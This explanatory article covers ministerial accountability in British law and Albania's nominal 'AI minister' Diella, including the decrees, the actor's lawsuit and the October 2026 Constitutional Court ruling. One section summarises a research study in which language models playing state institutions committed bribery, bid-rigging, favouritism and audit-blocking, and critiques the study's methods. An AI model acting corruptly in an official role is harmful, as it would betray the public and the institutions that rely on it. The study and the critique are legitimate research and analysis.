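# Who answers for decisions when an AI system holds a government title

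## How people in public office answer for decisions

Accountability in government means that a person who holds public office must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Ministers answer to parliaments, officials answer to ministers, courts and auditors, and governments answer to voters. Legislators and judges developed these arrangements for human office-holders. Governments now hand parts of their decisions to software, and in September 2025 Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Whether such a title changes anything depends on how people in office answer for decisions.

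### Giving account to a forum

The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he describes it as a relationship between an actor, who may be one official or a whole organisation, and a forum, the person or body to which the actor must answer. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor first explains what happened and why. The forum then asks questions, and may doubt the facts or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from bad press to a fine or dismissal.

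Judgement and consequences are worth treating as separate stages, although Bovens combines them, because many forums can judge but can't impose consequences. An ombudsman or audit office can expose waste and recommend changes, but usually has to leave enforcement to parliament, which can press the minister, who can press the agency.

The definition is deliberately narrow. A ministry that publishes all its data is transparent, but it has not given an account until a particular forum can ask about the data and judge the answers. Consultation before a decision does not count either, because an account concerns past conduct. Bovens also requires that the actor face possible consequences, even if none follow, to distinguish an account from information that an official volunteers.

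In a parliamentary democracy these relations form a chain. Voters hand power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. Many officials work on a policy, so outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a single body, the person at the top, every member equally, or each official in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last the fairest, though it requires the most investigation.

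### Four routes

Complaints about an official decision travel along four main routes:

- The political route runs through parliament and the head of government. Members question a minister, they can vote no confidence in the government, and the prime minister can dismiss. Sir Thomas Dugdale, Britain's agriculture minister, resigned in 1954 after this kind of pressure.
- On the administrative route, a person whom a decision affects appeals against it or asks a court for judicial review, in which judges examine whether the decision-maker had the power and used it lawfully. In 1943 a company called Carltona asked the English courts to strike down the requisition of its factory, and lost.
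- The civil route leads to money from the state. Gerry Adams, the former president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, applied for compensation after judges quashed two of his convictions.
- The criminal or disciplinary route leads to the individual. French officials had to appear before criminal courts over blood products contaminated with HIV.

British legislators have been changing the criminal law on misconduct by public officials. *Hillsborough Law Bill*, a government policy paper, explains that the Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public servants to act truthfully towards official investigations and would replace the old offence of misconduct in public office. The nickname "Hillsborough Law" comes from the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football fans died and after which the police covered up their own mistakes. The long title of the UK Parliament's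 *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* places the duty of candour on "public authorities and public officials", so both the organisation and the individual would owe it. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reported that the House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July. It was still a bill in late October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026).

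Success by one route does not guarantee success by another. A court can annul a decision without penalising anyone for it, as the Adams case shows. In July 1973 the British authorities in Northern Ireland detained Adams without trial under an order made by a junior minister. He tried twice to escape, and in 1975 courts convicted him of both attempts. Almost 47 years after the order, the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Adams* (2020) that only the Secretary of State in person could have made it. The order was therefore invalid and the detention unlawful, so the court quashed both convictions. No minister or official was on trial, and none lost a post or paid a fine because of the ruling. The judges also did not find that anyone had acted in bad faith.

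### Ministerial responsibility and the Crichel Down affair

The main rule of political accountability is ministerial responsibility. Ministers answer to parliament individually for their own acts and their department's, and jointly for the government's. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains that this joint duty, called collective responsibility, requires every minister to support and vote for a position once the cabinet has agreed it, or resign.

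Individual responsibility requires a minister to give Parliament information and explanations, and sometimes to apologise or put a failure right. When something has gone seriously wrong, people expect the minister to resign, according to the Institute for Government. Under the October 2025 version of the *Ministerial Code*, the British prime minister's rulebook for ministers, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign, but the offer goes to the prime minister rather than to Parliament. The prime minister is the final judge of a breach and can choose a milder penalty, such as a public apology or the loss of salary for a period.

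The textbook case of a resignation is that of Thomas Dugdale, the agriculture minister, over Crichel Down. Before the Second World War, the Air Ministry bought 725 acres of downland in Dorset as a bombing range. In 1950 the land passed to the Ministry of Agriculture, and an independent commission decided to equip it as a single farm. Two years later, Commander Marten asked for the return of the part that had belonged to his wife's family. Dugdale refused because food was short and the commission expected one large farm to produce more. The land went to Crown Lands, which managed the Crown's hereditary estates and already had a tenant in mind. Other applicants had been promised consideration, but nobody told the people handling the sale in time.

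Rumours of corruption spread, and Dugdale ordered a public inquiry. Sir Andrew Clark, the lawyer who conducted it, found no bribery or personal dishonesty but criticised five civil servants. Clark's report excused the minister from responsibility for the muddles, according to *At Westminster*, a Spectator column from that June.

Dugdale's speech to the House of Commons on 20 July 1954 lasted about three quarters of an hour and was mostly explanation (Hansard, 1954, the official record of debates). He accepted full responsibility for his officials' mistakes, maintained that his own decision of 1952 had been right, and announced his resignation in his last sentence. The government also agreed to move one of the five civil servants to other duties. The tenant kept the farm. Dugdale offered to sell the land to a successor of the former owners, but only with the tenancy attached. Unlike in Adams,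 where the decision was overturned and no one faced consequences, a minister and an official left their posts over a decision that stayed in force.

Later in the debate, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, set out what a minister owes Parliament when officials act. He did not say that the minister must resign in any of the cases he described. The minister must defend an official who carried out an explicit order or acted properly within the minister's policy. If an official makes a minor mistake, the minister admits it, accepts responsibility and promises to correct it, without exposing the official to public criticism. If the official's conduct was reprehensible and the minister knew nothing of it, the minister need not defend it but must still tell Parliament what went wrong.

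George Brown, who spoke for the Labour opposition, said Dugdale resigned because his own backbenchers had "hunted and harassed him". Brown had an obvious interest in saying so, but Dugdale was defending his own decision, so Brown's explanation fits the facts better than the popular version, in which an honourable minister resigns over his officials' faults. The government won the vote that evening by 297 to 266. Only Dugdale left office, so collective responsibility had no consequences for his colleagues.

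### The Carltona principle

Dugdale had considered Crichel Down himself, but most decisions made in a minister's name never reach the minister, even though the statutes give the power to "the minister" or "the Secretary of State". English law deals with this through the Carltona principle, which comes from the factory case, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943).

An assistant secretary, a civil servant in the Ministry of Works and Planning, ordered a requisition under wartime regulations. The regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works, which in practice meant the minister, but no minister had looked at the matter. The Court of Appeal still upheld the order. The case note *Carltona* sets out Lord Greene's reasoning that ministers have functions "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". The official's decision therefore counts in law as the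 minister's. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision and for the choice of official, including any choice to leave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

This differs from ordinary delegation because the official receives no separate power. The principle also depends on the minister's duty to answer. The case note points out that it does not apply where the chain of accountability breaks, for instance because a statute makes the decision-maker independent of the minister.

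Sometimes a minister must decide in person, and courts look to Parliament's intention to determine when. In Adams, one paragraph of the legislation provided for the Secretary of State to make a detention order, and the next allowed either the Secretary of State or a more junior minister to sign it. Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, saw no reason to separate the two steps unless the Secretary of State had to make the order personally. The power was also a grave one, since it allowed detention without trial, possibly without limit. The workload was manageable too, as a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, considered every such order himself.

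The government has not accepted this. In *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (Benn, 2025), Hilary Benn, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, called Carltona "a vital principle for Government" and argued that the ministers of 1973 had understood the law correctly. He announced clauses that would treat a junior minister's detention order as having been the Secretary of State's from the start, and so bar compensation for Adams even though he won his challenge to the decision. The government was still promising to legislate in May 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Supreme Court Dillon Judgment Debate*, 2026).

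### Persons, legal capacity and offices

Lawyers use the word "person" more broadly than most people do. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, including companies and some public bodies. Legal capacity is the ability to perform acts with legal effect, such as signing a contract or issuing an order. A baby can own property but cannot sign a contract to sell it. A company can enter into such a contract, but a human being must sign on its behalf.

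Many public organisations are legal persons, so a citizen can sue one without finding out which employee made the mistake. But when Bovens wrote, most European countries gave all public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted the criminal liability of both central and local government. Companies have no such immunity. Solicitors Journal's *New law extends corporate criminal liability* (2026) reported that Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 widened the range of crimes for which a company can be liable when a senior manager commits them with corporate authority. Even then, a human being must commit the crime. Whether a legislature could or should make an AI system a legal person is a separate dispute.

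An office is a set of powers and duties that outlasts whoever holds it, and one human being can hold several. Dugdale was Minister of Agriculture and, because of that post, also a Commissioner of Crown Lands. He told the Commons that he had approved the Crichel Down sale in both capacities, which put him on both sides of it. When he resigned, the offices and their powers remained for his successor. Punishment, however, falls on the holder, because nobody can fine or imprison an office.

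### Three questions for every case

The official in the factory case could at least have explained the decision, but an official who relies on software may not be able to. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public servant who uses rating software to rank job applicants. She has had poor training and has little time, and her managers want her to use the software. If asked for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the ranking seemed the best method available. But she does not know why the software ranks people as it does, or that it is unsuitable for this post. Her managers and the software's developer could explain more, but they may have no duty to answer to the public.

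To see where accountability lies in a case like this, one has to ask three things:

1. Who holds the legal power to take the decision?
2. Who, or what, in fact determines the outcome?
3. Whom can a forum sanction if the decision is wrong?

In Carltona the minister held the power and an assistant secretary decided the outcome. Parliament could call the minister to account, and the minister could discipline the assistant secretary. In the hiring example the public servant has the power, but the software largely determines the ranking, and she is likely to bear any sanction. Loi and Spielkamp do not think punishing her would achieve accountability.

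## Albania's AI minister: the decrees, the title and the software

The rating software in Loi and Spielkamp's example helps an official but holds no position. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that software would join his cabinet. The president's decrees then gave Rama a new responsibility without giving the software any powers. Much of the press coverage missed this difference between the announcement and the decrees.

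### From help tool to cabinet announcement

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the site, launched it on 19 January 2025. Its name comes from the Albanian word for sun. Microsoft helped AKSHI build it and supplies OpenAI's language models through Azure, its cloud computing service. The models generate the replies, and AKSHI wrote the workflows and scripts that guide how the system handles a request. The first version answered typed questions, and a later one added speech and an animated woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. She has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha.

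Diella can tell people where to find an official document, but the portal's own systems produce it. Fortune (2025) reported that Diella had helped people access about 1 million digital inquiries and documents, while another count was some 36,000 documents and nearly 1,000 services by mid-2025. Both figures measure help with finding things, not decisions.

Rama's Socialist Party won the May 2025 election with 83 of the 140 seats in parliament. On 11 September he presented his new cabinet, which included Diella, to a party assembly. Diella would oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Rama promised a country where "public tenders are 100% free of corruption", as translated in the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints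 First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Akin Gump called Diella the "Minister for Public Procurement", but Rama uses the title Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

The announcement had no legal effect of its own. In Albania, the president appoints the prime minister by decree and then does the same for the ministers the prime minister proposes. Parliament votes on the cabinet and its programme before the ministers take their oath.

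### What the two decrees say

Press reports disagree about dates and articles, so the safest guide is the citation in the Constitutional Court's statement of October 2026. The full text appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). The court cites two provisions:

- Article 2 of decree no. 331 of 12 September 2025, "On the appointment of the Prime Minister".
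- The second sentence of Article 1, point 1, of decree no. 333 of 15 September 2025, "On the appointment of the Council of Ministers".

Under Article 2 of the September 12 decree, Prime Minister Rama also exercises "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", according to the English version in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Associated Press translation, which Manila Bulletin (2025) carried, has "creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister" instead. One version refers to an organisation and the other to an office-holder, but both assign the duty to Rama and give Diella no power. Both also make him responsible for creating the ministry or minister, which is odd wording for the appointment of a minister who already exists.

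The president's office explained Article 2 in much the same way. In a statement quoted in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*, it said that the president had so far appointed only the prime minister, and that the article assigned the prime minister "a specific function" that the winning party had proposed.

Three days later the president appointed 16 ministers, all of them human. Euronews Albania pointed out that Diella was not among them and gave Article 2 of the earlier decree as the reason. The opposition later challenged a sentence in the second decree. Its wording is probably close to that of the cabinet list the Albanian Government published after the swearing-in, where Rama's entry gives his post and adds that he "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual Ministry". The other 16 entries each name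 a person and a post, and Diella has no entry of its own. The new ministers swore their oath with a hand on the Constitution.

Several reports confuse the decrees or Diella's status. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) places Article 2 in the decree of 15 September. It also calls Diella "officially" a cabinet minister, a few paragraphs before explaining that it was missing from the list of ministers. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, dates the decree to 19 September but is right on the main point, that Diella "is not really part of the government".

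The president appointed a prime minister and 16 ministers, and made the prime minister responsible for a system with a ministerial name, so saying that Albania "appointed" an AI minister overstates the text of the decrees. Diella's position can be called a nominal office, a public title with none of the office's legal powers. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down both provisions. *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the court rejected the request in October 2026.

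Unlike the hiring example, the decrees name a person who answers for Diella, but they are vague about what he answers for. Responsibility for the system's "functioning" could mean keeping it running, or it could extend to every result it produces.

### The speech to parliament

Rama presented his programme to parliament on 18 September. The English text of his speech, which the Albanian Government published, opens with a warning to the opposition. Its members could have as much time as they wanted if they did not use their fists or bang on tables. Otherwise the government would stay only for the vote.

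Most of the speech dealt with innovation and AI, since Rama left the other subjects for his ministers to present. He gave Diella a "decisive role" in spreading AI through the administration. A new body called AI 4 would support it by recruiting Albanian and foreign experts and setting up companies in which the state would hold shares. He then said he regretted the hostility to Diella "as a member of the new Cabinet". In the next sentence he explained that the decree included Diella as part of his own responsibility, so it could address parliament only during his speaking time. He asked the chamber to give it the floor.

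Those two sentences are hard to reconcile. The ministers in the decree could present their own areas, but Diella could appear only during Rama's allotted time.

The screens in the chamber then showed a video message in a synthetic voice. DW reported that it included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that the message also included a complaint that critics had called Diella unconstitutional and that this had hurt. The script answered Rama's opponents in the first person, but nobody could ask it questions, so it was not an account under Bovens's definition.

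Opposition members banged on their tables, and the speaker cut the debate short. Fortune reported that the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, asked for the session to be repeated. Its members had accused the government of using Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how that would work.

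Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that the video was a political distraction and that the opposition "found itself debating an avatar" instead of the government's programme or legitimacy. Parliament did lose a chance to question a new government about its plans, but the video was not the only cause. The opposition already disputed the election result, and before the video played, Rama had threatened a short session.

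### Eighty-three assistants

Rama made his next announcement in late October 2025 at the Berlin Global Dialogue, a conference, where he described Diella as "pregnant" with 83 children. He meant that each of the 83 Socialist members of parliament would get a digital assistant, as The Business Standard's *Who is Diella?* explains, while the other 57 members would not.

The assistants would follow sittings, take notes and prepare proposals, according to Ukrainian News' *In Albania, "virtual minister" Diella will "give birth" to 83 AI assistants*. They would also tell members when someone had mentioned them in a debate. In Rama's example, a member goes out for coffee and forgets to come back, and the assistant later reports what was said.

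Under this plan, a system for which Rama is responsible would summarise debates and draft proposals for the parliamentary majority that keeps him in office. Note-taking is a modest service, but the arrangement is awkward because parliament is the main forum that can question him. A member could still check a summary against the record, but this would take extra effort.

### Has Diella decided a tender?

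Rama described the procurement work more precisely when he introduced the new justice minister, Besfort Lamallari, to the ministry's staff. In the version of the speech the Albanian Government published, he said that corruption enters tenders at two points. The first is the terms of reference, the conditions a bidder must meet, which an official can write to fit a favoured company. As an example, he cited a tender from before 2013 that required companies bidding to build a tunnel to have experience with musical systems. He said Diella would make this kind of favouritism impossible, "and for this we are working". The second point is the mass of documents that companies submit, which he said would become public.

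Publication and a check on tailored conditions could both be useful, but neither involves choosing a winner, and Rama presented both as work still to be done. Akin Gump described a much larger role, in which Diella would independently assess each bid.

Rama has also played down the role. At the launch of a platform called Startup Albania, he said that Diella processes data and gives quick answers but "does not make decisions". He added that people decide for it and that the government had not given it responsibility to govern. Euronews Albania reported the remarks in *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*.

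By October 2025 the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and DW found no evidence of a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Four months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported Semanaj's view that there was still no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. That same month, the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave Diella an award for forward-looking government innovation, selected from more than 1,500 submissions.

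The most recent official description of Diella is in the Constitutional Court's reasons, published on 9 November 2026. The court called it an AI platform that serves as an instrument for processing data in procurement and tender procedures, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). This goes further than Semanaj did, since it connects the software with tenders. However, the court considered the case on documents, and "processing data" could mean anything from sorting files to scoring bids. Zëri doesn't mention any specific tender that passed through the system.

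There is no public record of Diella evaluating a bid or awarding a contract. Its publicly visible work is guiding users around a website. Nobody can yet say whether it has made tenders cleaner, let alone 100% free of corruption.

### Could a machine in office be corrupt?

The promise rests on the idea that software has no relatives to employ and no bank account to fill. People can still misuse software, because they write its instructions, choose its data and decide whether to follow its output. Prosecutors have been investigating senior AKSHI officials over suspected irregularities in tenders. Whether an AI system with real authority would itself break the rules is a separate question.

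*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) describes a simulation in which each agent is a language model playing an institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, with its own goals, powers and limits. The paper cites Diella as an example of governments beginning to use AI in administration. At every step, an agent reads about the current situation and recent events, then writes what it will do. Another program, the "Game Master", passes on messages and works out the results. Its instructions do not tell it to introduce corruption, and it stops one agent from forcing another to act.

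The researchers ran the agents under three invented systems of government. The "communist" one has 21 institutions, central planning and a concentrated executive. The "socialist" one has 23, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a mixed economy. The "federal" one has 28, with separate branches that check one another. The labels do not refer to any real country.

A different language model then read the transcripts in short segments and scored them for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm to institutions. A run counted as corrupt if any segment passed set thresholds for seriousness and confidence. The table gives the middle of three measures, "core corruption", which covers eight offences including bribery, embezzlement, bid-rigging and favouritism.

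| Model playing the institutions | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Every model produced core corruption under at least two of the three systems. On the broadest measure, which includes offences such as blocking an audit, even the lowest rate was one run in ten. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails almost every time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results support this, with a core corruption rate of zero under one system and 60% under another.

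However, each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so a single run can change a result by about ten percentage points. Zero out of ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of around 31%.

The scoring may also overstate how many runs were corrupt. The researchers had people check 200 segments, and they agreed with 82% of the judging model's corruption flags. The model also missed about a quarter of the segments that people considered corrupt, which is why the paper describes its rates as mildly conservative. That may hold for single segments, but the study covers 28,112 segments and the table covers only 180 runs. An average run could therefore contain more than 150 segments, and one false alarm that clears the thresholds is enough to mark the whole run as corrupt.

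The paper's explanations are weaker than its basic finding. It credits the low "socialist" rates to distributed oversight, yet the "federal" system also spreads power and has an audit office, and Claude did worst there. The paper also suggests that sufficiently capable models overwhelm weak constraints, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every time, the 9-billion one did slightly better, and Claude, which is far more capable than either, did better still. It says that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but its table for that comparison lists the results as not reported.

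Language models given official roles wrote bribery and favouritism into their conduct without anyone offering them money, which undercuts the idea that a machine would be honest in office simply because it has nothing to gain. Some of this may be play-acting, since the models have learned from stories about governments, which often contain corruption. A government would want to know whether it was play-acting before handing real tenders to a model. These findings don't measure Diella's conduct, and Diella has no comparable authority to abuse.

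### The lawsuit over Diella's face and voice

The only known legal claim for money over Diella concerns the use of an actor's image and voice, not tenders. Anila Bisha, who has acted on stage and screen for almost 40 years, saw her face on the avatar while watching the cabinet presentation on 11 September. According to her court filing, she had signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the use of her image and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year. She says nobody told her that the avatar would become a minister.

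Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the company that helped to produce the avatar in Tirana's Administrative Court, Shehu reported. Shehu described the company as private, but Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) names it as Apel and calls it state-owned. Bisha wants €1 million for moral damage and asked the court to suspend the use of her face and voice until it rules. A government representative said the claim had no basis and left the matter to the court.

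Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, sees the case as more about personal data than copyright. Under Albanian law a person's face and voice are personal data, and using them for longer than agreed, or for another purpose, breaches the contract. Bisha's complaint could succeed on either ground. Addressing parliament as a minister is a different purpose from helping people use a website, and the agreed year ended in December 2025. The government could reply that the avatar is still the e-Albania assistant with a grander title, but it would then be playing down that title in court.

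People have stopped Bisha in public and called her "Minister Diella", and she told Shehu that she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament. The court set a hearing for 23 February 2026 on the temporary suspension, which would not settle the claim for damages. Bisha sued the prime minister and the organisations behind the avatar because Diella has no money to pay her and no legal capacity to defend a claim. The virtual minister is not a party to the case, although the headline on Shehu's report suggests otherwise.

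## The Albanian Constitutional Court's ruling on the AI minister

Bisha's lawsuit may settle who can use her face, but not whether the ministerial title was lawful. Thirty-nine members of parliament from the Democratic Party took that question to Albania's Constitutional Court, which checks laws and other public acts against the Constitution. They asked it to strike down the two provisions on Diella in the president's decrees of September 2025.

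The judges took up the case on 26 May 2026, considered it on documents alone, and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October. Top24's *Gjykata Kushtetuese del sot në komunikim zyrtar, pritet vendimi për ministren Diella* (2026) reported that the court's president, Fiona Papajorgji, had called a press briefing that morning. The court published its reasons on 9 November, when Rama's government had been in office for more than a year.

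The judges considered three of the court's powers and held that none allowed them to review these provisions of the decrees, so they did not rule on whether the decrees were constitutional. In their reasoning, they also explained why Diella is not a minister.

### The applicants' two complaints

According to the court's statement, which Epoka e Re printed in full, the applicants argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the Constitution or any law. They argued that this intruded on the powers of other state bodies and bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister.

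The applicants' complaint about a new structure depends on reading the decrees as creating one. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* also described them as creating a virtual ministry led by Diella. But the provisions only make Rama responsible for establishing and running such a ministry, and he can have that responsibility before the ministry exists.

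The complaint about responsibility is stronger. Article 94 of the Constitution limits the president to powers that the Constitution expressly gives him or that a law grants in line with it. Articles 96 and 98 let him appoint a prime minister and ministers, but neither mentions giving an appointee extra duties. Article 102 lists the prime minister's tasks and allows for others under the Constitution and the laws, but it doesn't mention presidential decrees.

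The government's best answer also comes from Article 102. The prime minister already coordinates and supervises the ministers and the other institutions of the central administration, including AKSHI, which runs Diella. On this view, the president's sentence only restated a responsibility Rama already had, which would make it redundant but seemingly harmless.

### What the Constitution requires of a minister

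Articles 95 to 105 govern the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet. They set out how a person becomes a minister and what follows from the post:

- The prime minister, the president and parliament all take part in the appointment, and a dismissal also takes a presidential decree (Article 98).
- The new minister swears an oath before the president (Article 99).
- The minister then runs an area of government under their own responsibility and can issue orders and instructions (Article 102).
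- The minister has the same immunity as a member of parliament, and may not hold another state post or help to run a commercial company (Article 103).

Diella went through none of these steps, and Rama could have the avatar renamed or switched off at any time without a decree.

Under Article 103 of the Albanian constitution, anyone eligible to be a member of parliament can become a minister. Article 45 gives the right to stand for election to citizens aged 18 or over, so a minister must be an adult Albanian citizen, which software cannot be. Some press coverage attributes a rule that ministers must be natural persons to Article 100, but that article covers how the cabinet works and contains no such rule. It does make cabinet acts valid only when signed by the prime minister and the minister who proposed them. One could argue that only a human being can sign, but this is a much less direct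 basis for the requirement than Article 103.

Under Article 80, members of the Council of Ministers must also answer questions from MPs within three weeks, and they can speak in parliament whenever they ask to. Diella needed part of Rama's speaking time to address parliament, and any question about Diella has to go to him.

The court has enforced the requirements for ministers before. In January 2019 Ilir Meta, then president, refused to appoint Rama's nominee for foreign minister, Gent Cakaj, because of security concerns. The court sided with Meta, according to Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President's Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister*. It held that the prime minister, parliament and the president share responsibility for appointing ministers, and that an appointment should ensure that the minister has the qualities the Constitution requires.

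If Rama had proposed Diella as an ordinary minister, the president could have justified a refusal much more easily than his predecessor Ilir Meta did with Cakaj. The decrees avoided that test by putting Diella under the prime minister's name, which left the president no candidate to assess. This partly supports the applicants' argument that the safeguards were bypassed. But those safeguards exist to keep unsuitable people from holding ministerial powers, and Diella received no such powers.

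### The court's statement on AI and public powers

Before turning to its jurisdiction, the court observed that the issue was new and that it had no earlier position on AI to follow. It then laid down the general principle that the use of AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers, for responsibility or for accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. The court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, under which a public body may act only where the law empowers it to.

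Procurement shows what the four verbs would mean in practice:

- **Create:** a ministry does not gain a power to blacklist companies because its software can identify suspicious ones.
- **Extend:** an official who may check whether a bid is complete cannot start judging its quality because a program makes that easy.
- **Transfer:** the body that awards a contract cannot hand the award to Diella by agreeing to follow its output.
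- **Replace:** an official cannot meet a legal duty to decide by pointing to a score on a screen.

The principle concerns legal power and applies less readily to influence. The public servant described by Loi and Spielkamp kept the power to decide, so no legal power had been transferred, but the software largely determined the ranking. To apply the Albanian principle to her, a court would have to ask whether she had really made a decision, and the statement of 8 October does not set a test for that.

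The ruling also leaves some room for legislation. The court ruled out the use of a tool as a source of power, but an act of parliament would be a different source. The judges did not have to answer whether the Constitution would allow a law that lets software decide something. Their statement still helps anyone who later challenges an act that an official attributes to Diella, because the official could not rely on Diella's title as authority for it.

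### Three grounds for review

Article 131(1) of the Constitution lists the kinds of case the court can decide. The judges considered items c, ç and e on that list.

#### Letter c: normative acts

Under letter c, the court reviews normative acts, which are general rules issued by central and local bodies. This review is abstract, meaning the court can examine a rule even if it has not harmed anyone. One-fifth of the members of parliament, or 28 of 140, can request it, so the 39 applicants were more than enough.

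The kind of act they had challenged was a problem for their case. The court accepted that the wording could have a legal effect on one individual, the prime minister. But it found that the wording had no independent constitutional effect that created new powers or structures, and said that in any case the effect was not normative.

A case about TikTok shows the kind of act that letter c is meant to cover. On 6 March 2025 the Council of Ministers adopted temporary measures against the platform's harmful effects, which the Association of Journalists of Albania and the Albanian branch of the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network challenged (Constitutional Court of Albania, 2026). The measures applied to everyone in Albania who used TikTok. A sentence that gives one named prime minister one task is very different, and the court's reasoning on this point is hard to fault.

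However, besides deciding whether they could hear the case, the judges answered the applicants' first complaint by finding that the decrees created no new structure. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported in its headline that no new ministry is created. The Democratic Party lost its case, but the court ruled that Rama's virtual ministry doesn't exist in law.

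#### Letter ç: disputes between powers

Letter ç covers disputes over which branch or body of the state holds a power. Whether such a dispute exists depends on the powers at issue and on how one body's act affects another's, regardless of whether the bodies admit to a conflict. The president and the prime minister agreed about the decrees, but the court did not accept that this ruled out a dispute.

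But an applicant must also have standing, the right to bring that particular case. The court held that the 39 members could not raise a conflict over powers because they were not a party to one and the decrees did not directly affect them.

The prime minister has standing when a dispute affects his own powers. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 08 Date 06.02.2026* (2026) dealt with such a request, about the immunity of a member of the Council of Ministers and the powers of the bodies that propose, appoint and approve ministers. A parliamentary minority can also have a power of its own to defend. Another of the court's judgments concerns a group of at least a quarter of the members of parliament who wanted committees of inquiry, one into Albanian officials' dealings with Charles McGonigal, a former FBI agent, and another into the use of state resources in the May 2025 election.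 Article 77 of the Constitution obliges parliament to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members ask for one, so these members were defending their own power, unlike the Diella applicants, who were defending powers that belonged to others.

A dispute can exist even when everyone involved denies it, but only those involved, or someone whose powers it directly affects, can bring it to court. The president signed the decrees and Rama welcomed them, so neither has an obvious reason to sue. Parliament might claim that the decrees bypassed its role in approving ministers, but Rama's party holds the majority there.

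#### Letter e: eligibility for office

Letter e lets the court decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, whether they hold another position incompatible with it, and whether they were validly elected or appointed. The court confirmed that this provision covers ministers, but found no actual office-holder whose eligibility or appointment it could examine, whatever terms the decrees used.

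If a president appointed a 16-year-old as minister, the court could review the appointment under letter e because it would breach the age requirement. Oddly, the court had nothing to review in Diella's case because Diella fails every requirement so completely, including those for age and citizenship.

### Why Diella is neither a minister nor a ministry

The reasons published in November discuss Diella's legal status in more detail. Zëri, relying on the Albanian news agency ATSH, quotes two passages. In one, the court describes the virtual minister as an AI program without physical form, not a natural person with legal capacity and the ability to act independently. According to the court, it therefore has no rights of its own, cannot take part in civil or administrative dealings as a separate subject, and is not covered by the rules on eligibility, incompatible posts and the verification of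 elections.

In the other passage, the court treats a ministry as a legal person with its own organisation, assets and liability for what it does. The virtual ministry has none of these. A ministry also works under the direction and authority of a minister, and Diella, which was supposed to provide that direction, isn't a natural person.

The English versions of the decrees differ on whether Rama was to create a ministry or a minister. The difference hardly matters after this ruling, because neither exists in law.

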